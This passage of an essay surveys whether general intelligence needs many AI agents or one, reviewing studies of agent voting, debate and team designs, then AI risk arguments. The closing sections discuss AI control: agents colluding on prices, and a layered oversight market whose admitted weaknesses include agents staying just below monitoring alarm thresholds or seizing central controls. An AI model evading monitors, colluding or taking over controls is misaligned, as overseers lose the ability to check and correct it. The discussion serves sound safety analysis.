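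The same can be done with agents of any size. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, gives the standard definition of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other if it has the right program. Suppose that two programs, Ann and Bob, are running on separate computers and sending each other messages. A single computer with enough memory can get the same result as follows:

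1. Run Ann for one step and save her memory.
2. Put any message she has sent into Bob's memory.
3. Run Bob for one step, save his memory and deliver his messages to Ann.
4. Repeat.

If the programs use random numbers or receive information from outside, the single computer needs the same numbers and information at the same points. The method still works with 1,000 programs, but one computer would take about six weeks to do what 1,000 similar computers do in an hour. The single computer also cannot control robot arms in two cities at once unless someone connects them to it.

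So if a group of computer programs can have general intelligence, one computer can run that group. A defender of the social view may reply that this computer would contain many minds rather than one. That may be a reasonable way to count minds, but it is no longer an objection to AGI as engineers understand it, because they could build, switch on and use the computer as a single system. To show that many systems are necessary, the defender would have to argue from training history, diversity or cost.

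It is plausible that, in practice, a system must learn among other learners to become intelligent. But AlphaZero needed only copies of itself to learn from, and it could play without them once training was over. Anyone who copies its weights to a new computer gets a program that plays just as well, even though it has never played an opponent there.

A learner that trains only against copies of itself may never discover a weakness they all share, as the Go program KataGo failed to discover its weakness in handling encircled groups of stones. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, against several pools of opponents, some of which specialised in finding its faults. This is good evidence that varied opponents help. But those opponents were also programs, all created and trained by one company, and AlphaStar didn't need them when it later played against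 people.

Many computers working at once finish sooner than one computer doing the tasks in turn, and small specialised programs may be cheaper to run than one that can do everything. These are good reasons to build many systems, but a single general system could be expensive and still be possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether teams of language-model agents do better than a single system at the same cost.

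Language models further weaken the argument from training history, because a single model already gets a social history secondhand from human writing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues object that learning from existing data has limits. A system that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, they say, could not have predicted the pattern of bright and dark bands that light makes after passing through two narrow slits. They may be right, but a society of such systems could not have discovered the pattern just by talking either. A single system could do the experiment by itself if it had a lamp, a screen and a way to move them.

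## 2023 to 2026: one AI system compared with many

In 2023, programmers began connecting language models into teams. Typically, one agent divides up the work, several do parts of it, and perhaps one checks the results. The agents exchange messages in ordinary language. These teams make the social objection easier to test, because a researcher can give the same problem to one agent and to a team and compare the answers.

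### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate patchwork AGI with an example in which four agents together write a financial report on a company, though none of them can do financial analysis alone. Agent A divides up the task. Agent B searches for market news and the company's filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from them, and Agent D runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

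For a network like this to reach general ability, its agents need complementary skills. These can come from differences in training, tools or scaffolding, the ordinary software that controls when a model plans, searches or checks its work. The agents also need shared protocols for finding each other, sending tasks and reading replies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent are early examples. Finally, the transaction costs of setting agents up and getting them to work together have to be low.

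Suppose, for example, that a general model would charge $10 to write the report, and four specialists would charge $1.50 each, or $6 in all. The team is cheaper only if finding, briefing and checking each specialist costs less than $1. If the general model's price falls to $5, the team is more expensive even when coordination is free.

Tomašev and colleagues call this route to AGI highly plausible, but they don't claim it is the only one. The change could be gradual, as agents with new skills join the network, or sudden, if somebody introduces an orchestrator (an agent like A) that is much better at distributing work. The network might also include people. If people did all the hard parts, the network's general ability would be trivial, so Tomašev and colleagues require the agents to set the objectives and coordinate the work.

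The financial report is a weak example of an ability that only a group can have, because agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and an engineer could give all three tools to one agent. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026, the best models often completed tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more one agent can do, the less it needs other agents' skills, although it may still be worth paying a cheaper agent for routine work.

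### Necessary, likely or useful

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, had described a similar idea in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He imagined "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI services that each had a limited task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some would develop new services. Drexler thought superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from such a collection than from one all-purpose agent.

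Later events have partly matched this forecast. In 2019, translating, summarising and writing code usually required separate programs, whereas one language model can now do all three. But companies mostly sell these models as services for limited tasks, and many send easy requests to cheaper models.

Evans and colleagues make a bolder claim in a March 2026 essay in *Science*. They call the traditional picture of a single machine mind improving itself until it far surpasses humanity "almost certainly wrong". They argue that intelligence made its earlier leaps when primates formed larger groups, when people acquired language, and when writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. Each time, individuals joined into a larger unit, and they expect AI to follow the same path. An agent with a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy a subtask and recombine the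 results.

The historical pattern is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The paper says that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but the largest recent comparison of primate brains found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Evolution also had fewer options than engineers have. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on a few hundred calories a day, so cooperation between individuals may have been the only practical way to get much further. Engineers can connect many models, but they can also give one model more memory and computing power.

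In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take human-level AGI as their starting point and ask how it might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). By their definition, an ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. They describe four routes, which could all progress at once: larger models with more computing and data, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of agents, and AI that speeds up AI research.

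| Work | What many systems would bring about | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Superintelligent abilities | Likelier than a single agent |
| Tomašev and colleagues | The first AGI | Highly plausible, not necessary |
| Evans and colleagues | The next great increase in intelligence | Several perspectives are necessary, though one model can contain them; many systems are the expected route |
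| Genewein and colleagues | Superintelligence, once AGI exists | Useful, and one route of four |

None of them claims that an AGI must consist of several separate systems. Their forecasts depend on how much agents gain by working together, and researchers can measure that gain.

### Three votes

The simplest way to combine agents is to let them vote. Suppose that three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

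0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the vote is right 78.4% of the time, though the agents never exchange a word and none of them has become any cleverer. But agents that share the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If all three give one shared answer half the time and are independent the other half, the vote is right

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.742

or 74.2% of the time. If they always share an answer, the vote is right 70% of the time, and the second and third agents are a waste of money.

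A more different agent does not always help. If an independent agent that is right only half the time replaces the third agent, the majority is right when both good agents are right (0.49), or when they disagree and the new agent picks the right side (0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21). The total is exactly 70%, no better than one good agent alone.

Real models gain from voting, but less than independent voters would. The DeepSeek model that scored 71% on a mathematics competition after training reached about 87% when it answered each question 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer. If the attempts had been independent, with a 71% chance of success on every question, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The gain was smaller because the model solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and voting does not help with problems that most attempts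 get wrong.

A single model can answer the same question several times and choose its most common answer. A team of agents therefore has to do better than this kind of vote before anyone can credit the improvement to the agents' conversation.

### Debate

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues reported one of the best-known early results for teams. Three copies of a model answered school maths problems, read one another's answers and answered again. This debate raised accuracy on 100 problems from 77% to 85%. A plain vote among three copies scored 81%, so about half the improvement required no debate, and with so few problems the other half could have been luck.

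Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine later studies of teams. One of them, which Choi and colleagues published in 2025, is especially informative because it separates the effect of voting from the effect of debate. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, one agent scored 67.0%. A vote on five agents' first answers, given before any agent had read the others', scored 74.7%. After the agents debated, the score was 71.5%, so debate lost nearly half of the vote's gain over one agent.

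A simple model explains how debate can make a team worse. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right. In each round, suppose that a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability *a*, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. The share then changes by

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a team that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Even agents that are twice as likely to correct a mistake as to make one will therefore do harm if they were good enough to begin with. The model is crude, since real agents are more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with them.

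Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 250 multiple-choice questions. After three rounds the team scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much. However, all five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts. Treating agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have misled people far more often with the debate.

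### The same budget for one agent

Teams of agents usually use more computation than the single agent they are compared with. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude models outperformed a single Claude agent by 90% on the company's own test of research tasks. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win on equal terms. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that members of a team write after reading *C*. Whoever relies only on the messages cannot know more about the answer than someone who has all of *C*:

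*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is that if some method gets the right answer from the messages, a single agent could write the same messages to itself and apply that method. The messages are a summary, so they can omit important information but cannot add any.

This is correct if an agent makes perfect use of the information it has. But the message "3,599 = 59 × 61", which adds no information in this technical sense because the factors follow from the number, still helps an agent that has not worked them out. Models also tend to miss facts in the middle of very long documents, so a team in which each agent reads one chapter could do better than one agent that reads the whole book, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge.

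They tested single agents against five team designs, using models from three families and questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With only 100 tokens, too few for any useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29% and debating teams 37%. With 500 tokens, the averages were 39% and 38%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

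"Outperform" in the title slightly overstates the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that the teams in this study trailed single agents by an average of 0.7 percentage points over 96 comparisons. Half of these comparisons used a design in which workers take turns on successive steps, much as one agent would. Without that design, the teams were ahead by 0.2 points. The results are best read as a tie, which means that the teams' extra machinery did not improve results on these questions.

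Across the nine studies, there were 474 comparisons between a team and either a vote among separate attempts or a single agent on a similar budget. The team did not come out ahead in 74% of them, and it trailed by an average of 4.2 points. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one attempt by a single agent and the researchers had also tested a vote. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the vote. But six of the nine studies set out to check claims about teams sceptically, so these figures do not show how often teams help in general. Most of the tests also gave every agent the same question and the same information, so the agents had little to share with one another.

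### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used tasks more like ordinary work, in which an agent has to look things up, use software and react to what happens. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs together, without a vote.
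- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
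| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Across all tasks and designs, teams scored from 81% higher to 70% lower than the single agent. The average was a decline of 0.3%, which is almost useless for predicting how a team will do on any particular task.

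The two extreme cases were financial analysis and Minecraft. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's legal filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the company's operations. A single agent tended to go through the sources one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough of them. In Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three actions: look up the recipe, put six blocks in place and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. By the time a third agent could start crafting, the team had used much of its budget on messages.

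The financial result is the best evidence here for the patchwork hypothesis, and its task is nearly the same as that of Agents A to D. But these agents were copies of one model or closely related models, with the same tools, rather than specialists with different skills, so the team gained by covering more material and checking more results. Some of the teams' advantage may also have come from extra work. Kim, Gu and colleagues limited every system to the same total number of steps, but centralised teams took about 28 turns per task and single agents about 7.

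Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. Their own averages for office tasks are an exception, with single agents completing 62.9% of the tasks and decentralised teams doing slightly better. If the rule is roughly right, then as the underlying models improve, teams become unnecessary for some tasks that used to need them, while people start giving teams harder ones.

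### Why teams fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues read records of failed teamwork among AI agents and identified 14 kinds of failure. They sorted these into three groups, all of which also occur in human organisations: poor instructions or design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, single agents forgot or ignored something they had already learned in 16% to 25% of cases. Centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, reduced this to about 8%. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated arrangements, misread messages or mixed up their tasks in 12% of cases. The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but this is an estimate, from the teams' logs, of how much extra work their mistakes caused rather than how many more tasks they failed. Depending on their design, teams failed only about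 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

A team may also fail because its members do not share what they know. Psychologists study this in human committees with tasks called hidden profiles, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a task for language models. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Each agent also saw two of six further facts, and those six together showed that another candidate was better.

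| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Five agents debating, but receiving messages about other questions | 24.8% |
| Five agents debating normally | 18.2% |
| Five agents voting without debate | 7.7% |

The debating agents did worse than they would have by guessing. All of them mentioned every private fact they had in only 6% of cases. An agent almost never changed its answer when the other four agreed with it on the wrong candidate, whereas irrelevant messages did break up the agreement. These agents were copies of the same small Llama model as before, and a better model might share more, but a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, also failed when the facts were divided. In a 50-question test, it got every question right when it had all the facts and every question wrong when they were divided among five copies. It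 did 94% of its writing in private reasoning that the other agents could not read.

This result counts against the view that intelligence comes from combining perspectives. One agent with the complete file did far better than a team whose members had different information, even though such a team should have the most to gain from talking. The lesson for an engineer is to put the facts in one place when possible. If the file is too long or belongs to several companies that refuse to share it, the engineer has to choose between a badly informed agent and a team that needs careful design.

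Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve for the number of turns a team of *n* agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

This gives 69 turns for 6 agents and 157 for 10, though it is an extrapolation from small teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams that build applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, and beyond that total token use grew faster than the number of agents.

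### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues base much of their case on an experiment on single models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems. The researchers used another model to count signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer, or an objection to an earlier step. After adjusting for text length, questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in the text of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without training in reasoning.

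They then tested whether the conversational style causes better answers. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy doubled from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

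In another experiment, a model with 3 billion weights was rewarded for correct answers and correct formatting, but not for sounding like a conversation. It still began to question and contradict itself as its accuracy rose. Models first trained on example dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue model in one pair had reached 38% accuracy and the monologue model 28%. In a second pair, built on a different model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. In the first case, a model trained on neither eventually caught up, so the dialogues sped up learning but were not required.

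The steering experiment is good evidence that something about the conversational style helps. But people working alone also say "Oh!" and "wait" when they notice a mistake. When the surprise pattern was strengthened, the model checked its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle, so checking its own work may explain the benefit without any society of simulated people. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that such habits account for only part of the improvement, but that estimate depends on another model's count of four particular habits. They say they do not take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of one.

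Kim, Gu and colleagues count an agent that criticises its own reasoning as a single agent, whereas Kim, Lai and colleagues call the same process a society of thought. Under either description, one model produces all the reasoning in one stretch of text. These experiments suggest that if intelligence does require debate, a single system can supply both sides of it.

Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO deliberately uses the same principle. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the others for consistency. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

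That result compares AI with doctors, but an earlier one is more useful for comparing a panel with a single agent. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, was right 78.6% of the time and ordered tests worth about $7,850 per case. When the same model played all five roles on the panel, the tests cost much less, about $2,400 per case, but accuracy barely rose, to 79.9%. When several panels worked on each case and the system combined their conclusions, accuracy rose to 85.5%, but the tests cost nearly as much as those ordered by the model alone.

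### Ten thousand agents

The largest teams of AI agents so far have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. In the same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under the direction of one researcher.

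These results are far better than the experiments with five debating agents would suggest. Mathematics suits large teams because a proof consists of many smaller statements, which different agents can prove at the same time. A program can then check each proof, so mistakes do not spread and agents do not have to persuade each other. The agents also do not all have to communicate with each other. Ten thousand agents form nearly 50 million pairs, too many for any useful arrangement to have them all debating.

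The runs also show that many agents can do a lot of work quickly. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken one agent about 100 years. Fifty agents working for 11 days would do as much as one agent in a year and a half. But that speed comes from using more computers. To find out whether cooperation added anything else, OpenAI would need to run 10,000 agents that never exchange results and see how far they got.

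Single systems have also achieved strong results. In the tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, one agent fixed software bugs better than every kind of team. DeepSeek's training raised its model's score on the mathematics competition by about 55 points, while voting among 64 of the model's answers then added only 16. These results show that improving one model can help more than running it many times. However, the problems were much easier than Navier–Stokes, so the results do not show that one agent could have solved it in any practical length of time.

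Whether 10,000 copies of one model are many systems depends on whether we count by weights or by experience. The copies have the same weights, as identical twins have the same genes, but they come to differ through experience. For example, an agent that has spent two days on one step of a proof has notes that the others lack. Unlike twins, who cannot merge their memories, an agent can pass its notes to another copy in seconds. Genewein and colleagues are willing to call millions of such copies a single superintelligence.

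The copies should count as one system in evaluating the objection that no single system could have general intelligence. This is because a company has to train only one model to get all of them, and one computer could run them in turn.

Teams of identical copies are weak evidence for the patchwork hypothesis, which requires agents with different skills. Genewein and colleagues point out that specialisation in today's teams is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions, and that teams often gain from working in parallel instead. They leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts.

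A fairer test of the hypothesis would compare a team of different models with a team of copies of its best member. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with 13 mixed teams doing web research. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. But all the models in these teams were generalists, and a network of specialists, each better at its own job than any general model, might do much better.

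## What the objections imply for AI risk and alignment

Some sceptics use both objections as reasons not to worry about advanced AI. They argue that if no machine can have general intelligence, nobody needs to fear one that outthinks humanity. Denning also thinks machines will never reach human intelligence, but he concludes from tacit knowledge that they are dangerous partly because of what they fail to understand.

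### Impossible, therefore harmless

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject both steps in the argument from tacit knowledge to safety, which are that tacit knowledge makes AGI impossible and that only AGI would be seriously dangerous.

They argue against the first step mostly by pointing out that engineers have built many things earlier sceptics thought impossible, and that neural networks keep extending what machines can do. They compare a sceptic who points to the mistakes of current AI with someone who cites the faults of a dumbwaiter, a small lift for food, as proof that skyscrapers will never have fast lifts. The analogy works only because we already know that fast lifts are possible. The faults of a perpetual motion machine, by contrast, are a sign that nobody will build a better one. They also challenge sceptics to prove that superintelligence could never arise. That is fair to ask of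 Landgrebe and Smith, who say that mathematics rules out AGI, but not of someone who only thinks AGI is unlikely.

Their answer to Fjelland, who thinks a machine would need a body, a childhood and a culture, is weaker still. They say he underestimates people, who may be ingenious enough to build a machine that does without them. But this gives no reason to think such a machine would work.

They do better against the second step. The science writer Michael Shermer argued that AI will not turn on people because it has no emotions, such as aggression. They quote the reply that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions either but still steers towards its target. They also describe computer viruses as malevolent AIs of very low ability. A virus understands nothing about the people whose files it destroys, so a system can do harm without human common sense.

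It is less clear how much harm a machine without tacit knowledge could do. To defeat a whole society, it would probably have to predict, persuade and deceive people, and it would be bad at that if it knew nothing of their unwritten customs. So if the objection from tacit knowledge were right, there would be a limit to the harm a machine could do by itself, but the machine still wouldn't be safe.

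Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also write that even a tiny probability of superintelligence counts against the sceptics if we multiply it by infinity. They concede in their notes that this argument is weak and resembles Pascal's wager. An ordinary calculation makes the point better. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI is impossible, but thinks that if it is possible, people will build it, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. That person should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which is high enough to justify a lot of safety research.

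### Clever enough to know better

The social objection leads to a different argument for safety. People acquire intelligence, common sense and a sense of right and wrong together, by growing up among other people. If intelligence is inseparable from socialisation, a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people want. An earlier survey by Yampolskiy alone (2021) lists a similar argument, that an AI as capable as the pessimists expect would not make dumb mistakes.

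Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that "intelligence is clearly separable from socialization", but they give no evidence for this. They mention intelligent people who lack common sense or ethics, but a swindler lacks ethics and is still socialised. He knows whom his victims trust and what they would be too embarrassed to report to the police, and he learned this by living among people.

The swindler also illustrates their other point, that knowing what people want is different from doing it. This is enough to answer the sceptic, because if a thoroughly socialised mind can still have bad goals, it does not matter whether intelligence can develop without socialisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But the thesis is only about what is possible, not how often intelligent systems will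 have bad goals. A model that learns from human writing also picks up people's moral ideas, which may make good behaviour more likely.

The writer Magnus Vinding makes another social argument for safety. He thinks it highly unlikely that a single machine could become more powerful than human civilisation with all its machines. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that machines do not get tired and have fewer built-in limits, but they do not compare the strength of the two sides. A better answer is that civilisation's machines may not stay on its side. If AI agents come to do most of the work, they could do great harm together without any one of them defeating everybody else.

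Evans and colleagues make an argument similar to Vinding's when they warn that fear of a single machine mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But they do not dismiss the risks, and they want governments to concentrate on how large numbers of people and agents interact.

### Denning: too limited to be safe

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people want it to. Denning doubts that anyone can do this reliably. His reasoning starts from the claim that nobody can encode tacit knowledge as data, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. The meaning of an instruction depends on unstated context, such as whether the speaker is joking or what a culture values. A machine that cannot read this context will sometimes misunderstand what people intend.

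Denning adds that people, in turn, cannot read the tacit knowledge that neural networks develop. "We are aliens across an uncrossable divide," he writes. He expects networks of automated agents to cause severe problems without reaching human general intelligence, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

His starting point is too strong, because trained networks have learned many things that nobody stated. Alignment may also require less than he assumes. A new employee also lacks much of the context but can work safely by noticing when an instruction is unclear and asking about it. A machine might do the same, but we couldn't rely on this if Collins is right that language models tend to answer even when they lack good grounds.

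His ranking of the threats depends on his other beliefs. If human-level AI is impossible, so is a superintelligent takeover, and any real danger is greater. But he gives no reason for someone who thinks AGI is possible to rank the two in the same order. Denning disagrees with Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy about almost everything, but all three agree that AI does not need to match people to be dangerous.

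### What written rules leave out

Developers have three main ways to tell a model during training whether its answer was good. A program can check the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Another model can grade it against written principles. Or people can choose between two answers, and a network learns to predict their choices. In a common version of the third method, the network gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

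1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices. The people don't have to explain their choices, so the choices can convey preferences they could not put into words.

Written principles lack this advantage and also need interpretation. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Longer rules did not solve the problem, but the inspectors agreed more once they began reviewing one another's work.

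An incomplete rule does the most damage when a system is very good at following it. Suppose a story's quality is its plot score multiplied by its voice score. Both scores start at zero, and a writer has ten hours, each of which adds one point to either score. Spending five hours on each gives a quality of 25. If the written rule mentions only plot, a writer who follows it perfectly spends all ten hours on plot, and the quality is 10 × 0 = 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising an incomplete goal can be worse than not optimising at all.

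### Measuring the unstated part

In October 2026 Spangher and colleagues published the largest attempt so far to measure how much people's written standards leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them, covering 42 tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were real decisions made independently of the study, such as which papers a conference accepted, which jokes readers upvoted and which stories won awards.

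For each task, the researchers built three predictors of what people would prefer:

- One used only programs, which checked such things as whether code passed its tests.
- One added written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", and a language model judged how well each text met them.
- One was a network trained directly on the texts and the decisions, which could also use the scores from the programs and criteria.

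Each predictor's accuracy is how often it scored a preferred text above one that was not preferred, so guessing achieves 50%. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the written criteria reached about 66.5% and the trained network 79.2%. The criteria therefore captured 57% of the network's gain over guessing (16.5 of 29.2 points), and nobody had managed to state what accounted for the other 43%.

| What people decided | Share captured by programs and written criteria |
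|---|---|
| Which stories experts put on best-of lists | All of it |
| Which jokes readers upvoted | About 85% |
| Which research papers won prizes | 64% |
| Which papers a conference accepted | 61% |
| Which papers other researchers cited most | 58% |
| Which stories readers upvoted | 57% |

Programs and criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in each of coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more, with up to 28% of the preference unstated in coding and 26% in mathematics. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80%. In humour, programs could check only about a third of what the criteria captured, so the preference for upvoted jokes divides very roughly into 29% that a program can verify, 56% that people can state but a program cannot check, and 15% that is unstated.

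Even in mathematics, programs that checked answers for correctness barely predicted which one the questioner would accept on a question-and-answer website. Criteria such as a brief, clear argument were better predictors.

The unstated share tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues see this as support for Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The support is modest because crowds and expert juries differ in many ways besides size.

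The difference also affected choices. When the criteria and the trained network picked different papers as the most cited, the network was right 4.4 times as often. In another test, the researchers had language models write stories and other texts, then compared how the criteria and the network ranked them. The network's top-ranked text was on average at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked text was at only about the 60th percentile of the network's. Choosing texts by written criteria therefore seems to lose some of the unstated preference. The researchers did not train a model on either ranking, so they have not shown how large the effect would be in training.

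Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They tested several other explanations for the gap, such as missing criteria, weak judges and misleading clues in the data, and none fully explained it. But language models proposed or refined the criteria, or took them from existing guidelines, and no expert wrote any for the study. An experienced editor might be able to state more. The researchers say the network prefers stories with rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice, so people can name some of what the criteria leave out, even if those names are not enough for a language model to recognise it reliably.

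The data are also better evidence of taste than of morality. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and readers may upvote something they would not defend on reflection. A system that learned only from such choices would copy these faults.

The researchers defined the unstated part as what a trained network learned from people's decisions that the written criteria missed. Denning is therefore right that rules leave a good deal out, but machines can learn some of it anyway. The study cannot measure how much the network also missed.

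### When each agent is safe and the group is not

Researchers developed most alignment methods for a single powerful system. If general ability first appears in a network of agents, as in the patchwork hypothesis, aligning each agent may not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by reacting to the market. Customers then pay more even though each program does what its owner wants. It can also be hard to assign responsibility when harm results from thousands of small decisions by different agents.

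Their solution is to put agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection. They are frank about the weaknesses.

| Layer | Examples | Weakness they admit |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limited access to the outside world; identities tied to legal owners; automatic pauses | Every channel that makes agents useful is also a possible way out |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation; a reliable way to stop it and any tasks it has delegated | Strict containment of a single agent may be impossible |
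| Monitoring | Human overseers; searches for groups of agents whose joint ability suddenly jumps | Agents may learn to stay just below the alarm threshold, and there may be too much for people to check |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central controls |

The market would make agents pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent adding to the database would therefore pay a high fee if 95% of its contribution was already there and a low fee if the material was new and verifiable. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would also have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Safety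 checks cost money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones, but Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more.

As with voting among agents, extra layers help much less if they share weaknesses. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous action in ten, independent layers will all miss the same action about one time in 10,000, but layers that rely on copies of one model could all miss it as often as one time in ten.

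Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate the visible dealings between agents instead of understanding one opaque mind. This is plausible for payments and requests, but less so for the reasoning behind them, which agents may not share. Somebody would also have to build the proposed market and persuade companies to use it before general ability emerges, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about general ability that emerges unplanned, perhaps before anyone notices.

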